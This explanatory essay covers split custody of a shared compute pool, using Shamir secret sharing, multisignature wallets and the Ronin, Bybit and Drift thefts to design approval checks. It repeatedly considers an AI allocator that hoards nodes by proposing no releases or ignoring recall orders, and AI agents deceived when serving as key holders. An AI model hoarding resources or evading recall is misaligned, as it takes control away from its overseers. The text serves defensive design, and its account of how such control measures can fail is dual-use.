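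Layered approval is least effective against an allocator that protects its own reserve from cuts. The reviewers can block a six-month loan that shelters nodes from a cut, because three people would have to agree to it. But they see only the releases the allocator proposes, so it can keep its nodes by proposing none. Any request that has waited more than a day should therefore go straight to a person. One authorised person should also be able to recall a loan or shrink the pool without the consent of the allocator or the other reviewers.

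All of these checks run in software. Its administrator could raise the thresholds or mark a request as approved by all three reviewers, and the pool would release the nodes.

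## Splitting custody between several holders

Under split custody, a release requires a set number of separate holders to each use their own secret. An administrator without those secrets can't fake the holders' consent.

### Dividing a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock documents in a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With ordinary locks, every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist must carry keys to the 252 locks meant for groups that don't include him.

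Shamir replaced the locks with a curve. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random parabola that has a height of 7 at zero, such as

$$q(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x^2$$

and gives the five holders its heights at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can work out its height at zero. Holders 1, 2 and 3, for example, compute 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two holders can't do this, because parabolas through their two points can have any height at zero. The real scheme uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that every possible secret is equally likely to someone with only two shares.

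The scheme protects a key against both loss and theft. A single copy can be lost with its owner, but each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal the key. If any three of five shares can recover the key, the owners can lose two and still recover it, and a thief who has two learns nothing about it.

Shamir's example is a company whose executives each carry a card with one share of the company's signing key. A signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs a cheque and destroys the key, so the whole key exists in one machine for a moment. Threshold signatures avoid this by letting the holders produce one signature together without assembling the key. A multisignature cryptocurrency wallet gives each holder a complete key of their own, and money moves only when enough holders have signed. *BlockSci* (2017) found about 13% of all bitcoins in such wallets in August 2017.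 It also points out that these wallets make their access rules public, so a thief can see how many keys they need to steal.

### Three holders out of five

Suppose five people hold keys to the pool and any three can release nodes. Each has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the same chance of failure as the single allocator had. If those chances are independent, an intruder gets enough keys with probability

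$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.05)^i(0.95)^{5-i} \approx 0.12\%$$

That is one year in about 860, compared with one in 20 for a single holder. But splitting custody can also block releases. If each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, at least three of the five are unreachable 0.86% of the time, and the owners can't release anything until enough of them come back. With 20 large loans a year, this would delay about one loan every six years.

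| Signatures needed | Intruder gets enough keys in a year | Too few holders reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.27% |

With five holders, requiring more signatures makes theft less likely and delays more likely. Requiring four of seven signatures reduces both risks compared with three of five, but the owners would have to find seven people whose failures are unrelated.

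The calculation also treats keys stolen in different months as if the thief had them all at once. Shamir's scheme lets the owners issue fresh shares without changing the key, and old shares don't combine with new ones. If they did this every quarter, a thief would need three shares from the same quarter, and the chance would fall to about 0.008% a year. Reissuing shares only helps against a thief who copies a share and leaves, because one who is still inside a holder's computer gets the new share too.

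Independence between the holders matters far more than these refinements. If a tenth of each holder's 5% risk came from a cause that affects all five at once, the chance of theft would be 0.58%, five times as high as if their risks were independent, and most of it would come from the shared cause. That is only slightly below the 0.7% chance of losing as many nodes from sixteen independent margins.

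### Splitting the key or splitting the stock

Splitting the key divides control over one pool, so the organisation keeps the full saving from pooling. Dividing the pool itself limits how much one theft can take, but it gives up part of that saving. If the sixteen teams formed four groups with a pool each, every pool would need 2 × 20 × √4 = 80 nodes. The total would be 320, twice as many as in a single pool, and the extra 160 nodes would cost about $38 million in chips. With one holder per pool, the chance of losing at least two pools (at least 160 nodes) would be 1.4% a year.

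If the five holders are independent, splitting the key gives better protection without extra chips. Separate stocks are still useful when the lock itself is faulty, because a thief who gets past one lock reaches only 80 nodes. The owners could combine the two methods by keeping two pools of about 113 nodes each, which requires 66 more nodes than a single pool. But if the same five people used the same software for both pools, a single deception could empty both.

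### Ronin: four keys in one company

Ronin is a blockchain network built for the video game Axie Infinity, and its "bridge" held the money that players moved in from other networks. Nine computers called validators each had a key, and any withdrawal needed five of the nine keys. On 23 March 2022, thieves used five keys to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital coin worth one dollar, in two withdrawals. Fortune (2022) put the loss at around $622 million.

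According to Ronin's account of the breach, *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. The thieves tricked one employee, used that person's access to get into the company's systems and took control of all four keys, one short of the number they needed. The fifth validator belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation, which had let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf in November 2021, when the company was struggling with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the thieves could get the fifth signature through Sky Mavis's systems.

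With nine independent holders, each with a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of losing five keys is about 0.003%. If one company holds four of them, an intruder who breaks into it needs only one of the other five, and the chance rises to 1.1%. Once the company can also sign for a fifth holder, breaking into it is enough, and the chance is 5%, about the same as with a single key.

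Shamir had described this kind of arrangement as a feature, suggesting that a company's president be given three shares in order to sign alone. Sky Mavis acquired the same power through a temporary favour. In an earlier case, the cryptocurrency exchange Bitfinex, which lost money in August 2016, concentrated keys more openly. Its wallets needed two of three keys, and it owned two of them, according to *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019).

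Ronin took six days to discover the theft because it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. It then increased the number of validators to 11, with a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually. Adding validators helps only if separate organisations run them and the number of required signatures rises too. The owners of a compute pool should count the people and systems that can cause each key to sign, including an assistant who covers for a holder on holiday, rather than the official key holders.

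### Bybit: three valid signatures for the wrong transaction

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept part of its funds in a cold (offline) wallet. Moving money out required three of six signatures, according to Traders Union. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) gives the same count and presumes that all the signers were Bybit staff. On 21 February 2025, three of them approved what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet.

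The signers worked through a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. Attackers had taken over a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and added code to the page. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) explains that the signers saw an ordinary transfer while their signatures authorised a change to the program that controlled the wallet. The new program belonged to the attackers, who then emptied the wallet.

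The Block lists the assets stolen from Bybit as 401,347 ether worth $1.12 billion and three related tokens worth $320 million, a total of $1.44 billion. Other reports give totals from $1.43 billion to $1.5 billion, probably because they round or use prices from different moments. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that investigators had recovered or frozen $40 million, less than 3% of the total.

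The attack went through a developer's computer and a page that all three signers trusted, without breaking the cryptography or stealing a key. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers had found no flaw in the wallet's contracts or source code, and Bybit (2025) reported that investigators had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. Each had an interest in saying so, but both statements can be true given how the attack happened. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) notes that the wallet's contract had been audited but the approval interface had not. It also reports that attacks on people and procedures accounted for 65% to 75% of annual cryptocurrency losses from 2023 to 2025.

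The three signers may have been careful and guarded their keys well, but one altered page deceived them all. This is a common-mode failure, like a misleading summary that deceives every reviewer. If all five holders of the pool's keys read requests on one screen, and an intruder has a 1% chance each year of altering it, the chance of theft rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

They did have a second chance to notice, because each confirmed the transaction on a separate hardware device. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, told Communications of the ACM that they approved it without checking the full details there. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) likewise finds too little independent verification before approval.

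European payment rules address a simpler version of this problem by requiring the code that approves a payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, so that it becomes invalid if either changes. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* proposes a stricter check for cryptocurrency, in which each signer's own machine works out what the exact content would do before signing it. Each approval works only once and counts against a budget. For a pool, each holder's device should read the team, the number of nodes and the end date from the request it is about to sign, and at least some of the devices should run software from a different supplier.

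Approvals also need to expire. Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026, according to Cyber Management Alliance. Any two of the five members of its security council could together approve anything, and the attackers tricked two members into signing transactions in advance that handed over control of the platform. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, the attackers used a feature that keeps such transactions valid indefinitely, whereas ordinary ones expire after roughly 90 seconds.

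### Compute has no vault

The lessons of these thefts apply fairly directly to a cash reserve, since a bank account can also require several signatures. Compute is different because a node stays in the building when the pool lends it. A team gets to use the node when the scheduler starts the team's job on it or the node accepts the team's login. Even if five people guard their shares of a key perfectly, splitting the key doesn't protect the compute if the scheduler's administrator can start a job without the key. The owners have to decide which machine will require three signatures before it acts, and who can alter that machine.

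The scheduler could check the signatures itself, which would be easiest to build, but the administrator could remove the check. The nodes could instead accept a job only if it carries a ticket with three valid signatures. The ticket would name the team, the exact program, the number of nodes and the expiry date. An administrator would then have to alter every node he wanted to use. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes a way to detect such changes. AI chips use keys built into the hardware to prove to a remote party which approved software they are running, so nobody has to trust the computer that houses them.

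Renting the reserve from a cloud provider would put the check outside the organisation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use, and rates access control by cloud providers as deployable now, since providers already suspend accounts and restrict how many chips a customer gets. The organisation could agree with its provider that the provider will raise its limit only when three named people all ask. The organisation's own administrator could not then raise the limit alone, though a dishonest employee of the provider still could.

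*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second processor that sits between an AI chip and the outside world, inside a case that wipes its secrets if anyone tampers with it. This processor could block a very large training run unless the operator has a licence signed by all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. This would fully split custody of the compute, because the chip's owner couldn't run the job alone. By contrast, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would run only code approved by one international authority, which would again give custody to a single holder.

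Ansari finds no prototype of the version with several signatories and gives it his lowest rating, "speculative". He cites an estimate that controls inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. He also lists unsolved problems, including what should happen when a signatory doesn't answer. If the job goes ahead after a timeout, an intruder can get it through by keeping the holders offline. If the job stays blocked, anyone can keep the holders offline to stop the owners using their own nodes. The sixteen teams could avoid the worst of this by requiring signatures only for nodes from the pool, so that each team's basic 100 nodes keep running whatever happens to the holders. Petrie and colleagues similarly suggest a set of workloads that are always allowed.

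Holders of compute keys also have a harder time seeing what they are signing. A payment consists of an amount and a payee, but a job is a program, and signing the exact program proves only that the approved program is the one that runs. A job labelled as customer-service training could be mining cryptocurrency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses hardware-backed certificates that would record whether a job trains a model or uses one, but warns that an operator could leave part of the work unrecorded by mixing in chips that don't follow the rules. Software can also guess the type of job from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to fool them. None of these methods would show who benefits from a job, and Petrie and colleagues accept that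 their chips could not verify this.

### AI agents as holders

An AI agent could hold one of the five keys. It would be reachable at any hour, and it could read a whole job where a person might read only the label. If it were almost always available while the four people were each unreachable 10% of the time, the chance that too few holders could be reached would fall from 0.86% to about 0.37%.

Copies of one model should count as one holder, however many keys they have. Agents can fail together, as the copies of a single research model at OpenAI did in July. Suppose copies always fail together and the pool needs three of five signatures:

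| Who holds the five keys | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Five people, or four people and one AI | 0.12% |
| Three people and two copies of one model | 0.72% |
| Two people and three copies of one model | 5% |

If releasing the pool requires approval from three holders and two of them are copies of the same model, an intruder who deceives that model needs only one person's approval as well. If three holders are copies, the model can release the pool by itself, as Sky Mavis could at Ronin. The allocator also counts as a copy if it runs on the same model as one of the holders.

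An AI holder may not prevent theft, since the exchange Bybit had an AI system for inspecting suspicious withdrawals and it didn't stop the theft there. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems often look for unusual patterns, and that transactions can look normal when an attacker has gained access by deception. The system probably couldn't see the altered web page either. An AI holder would have to read the exact request rather than the page the other holders see.

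### Capture, misdirection and defence

Splitting custody helps most against capture, because a single stolen login, bribed reviewer or dishonest administrator is no longer enough to get an intruder into the pool. If the holders are independent, the expected loss from theft falls from 8 nodes a year to about 0.2. This protection does not cover the allocator's small loans, which are capped at 80 nodes.

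Splitting custody does much less to prevent misdirection. Holders who check that a request is genuine can still approve one that wastes the nodes. If the allocator fills fifteen routine requests before an urgent repair, each of the fifteen still comes from a real team and deserves a valid signature. To catch the problem, the holders would have to judge which work matters more, and they could make the same mistakes as any other reviewers.

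The expiry date on each ticket is the most useful protection against an allocator that defends its stock. Petrie and colleagues argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because whoever controls the chip can block a stop command. Similarly, an allocator might ignore an order to recall nodes, but it couldn't keep a job running on them after the ticket lapsed. If tickets last at most a week, three holders would have to renew a long loan every week. The nodes should also accept any ticket with three signatures, no matter who drafted it, so that the allocator can't keep its stock by proposing nothing.

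The holders could also hoard the reserve. Three of the five could refuse every release because they enjoy deciding who gets compute, so the owners need a way to replace holders without the holders' consent. An intruder would want to use that method too, since the attackers at Bybit and Drift both took control by changing the rules instead of ordering a payment. The owners could make every replacement wait a week and notify all five holders on the first day. The delay helps only if somebody reads the notices, and the theft at Ronin went unnoticed for six days.
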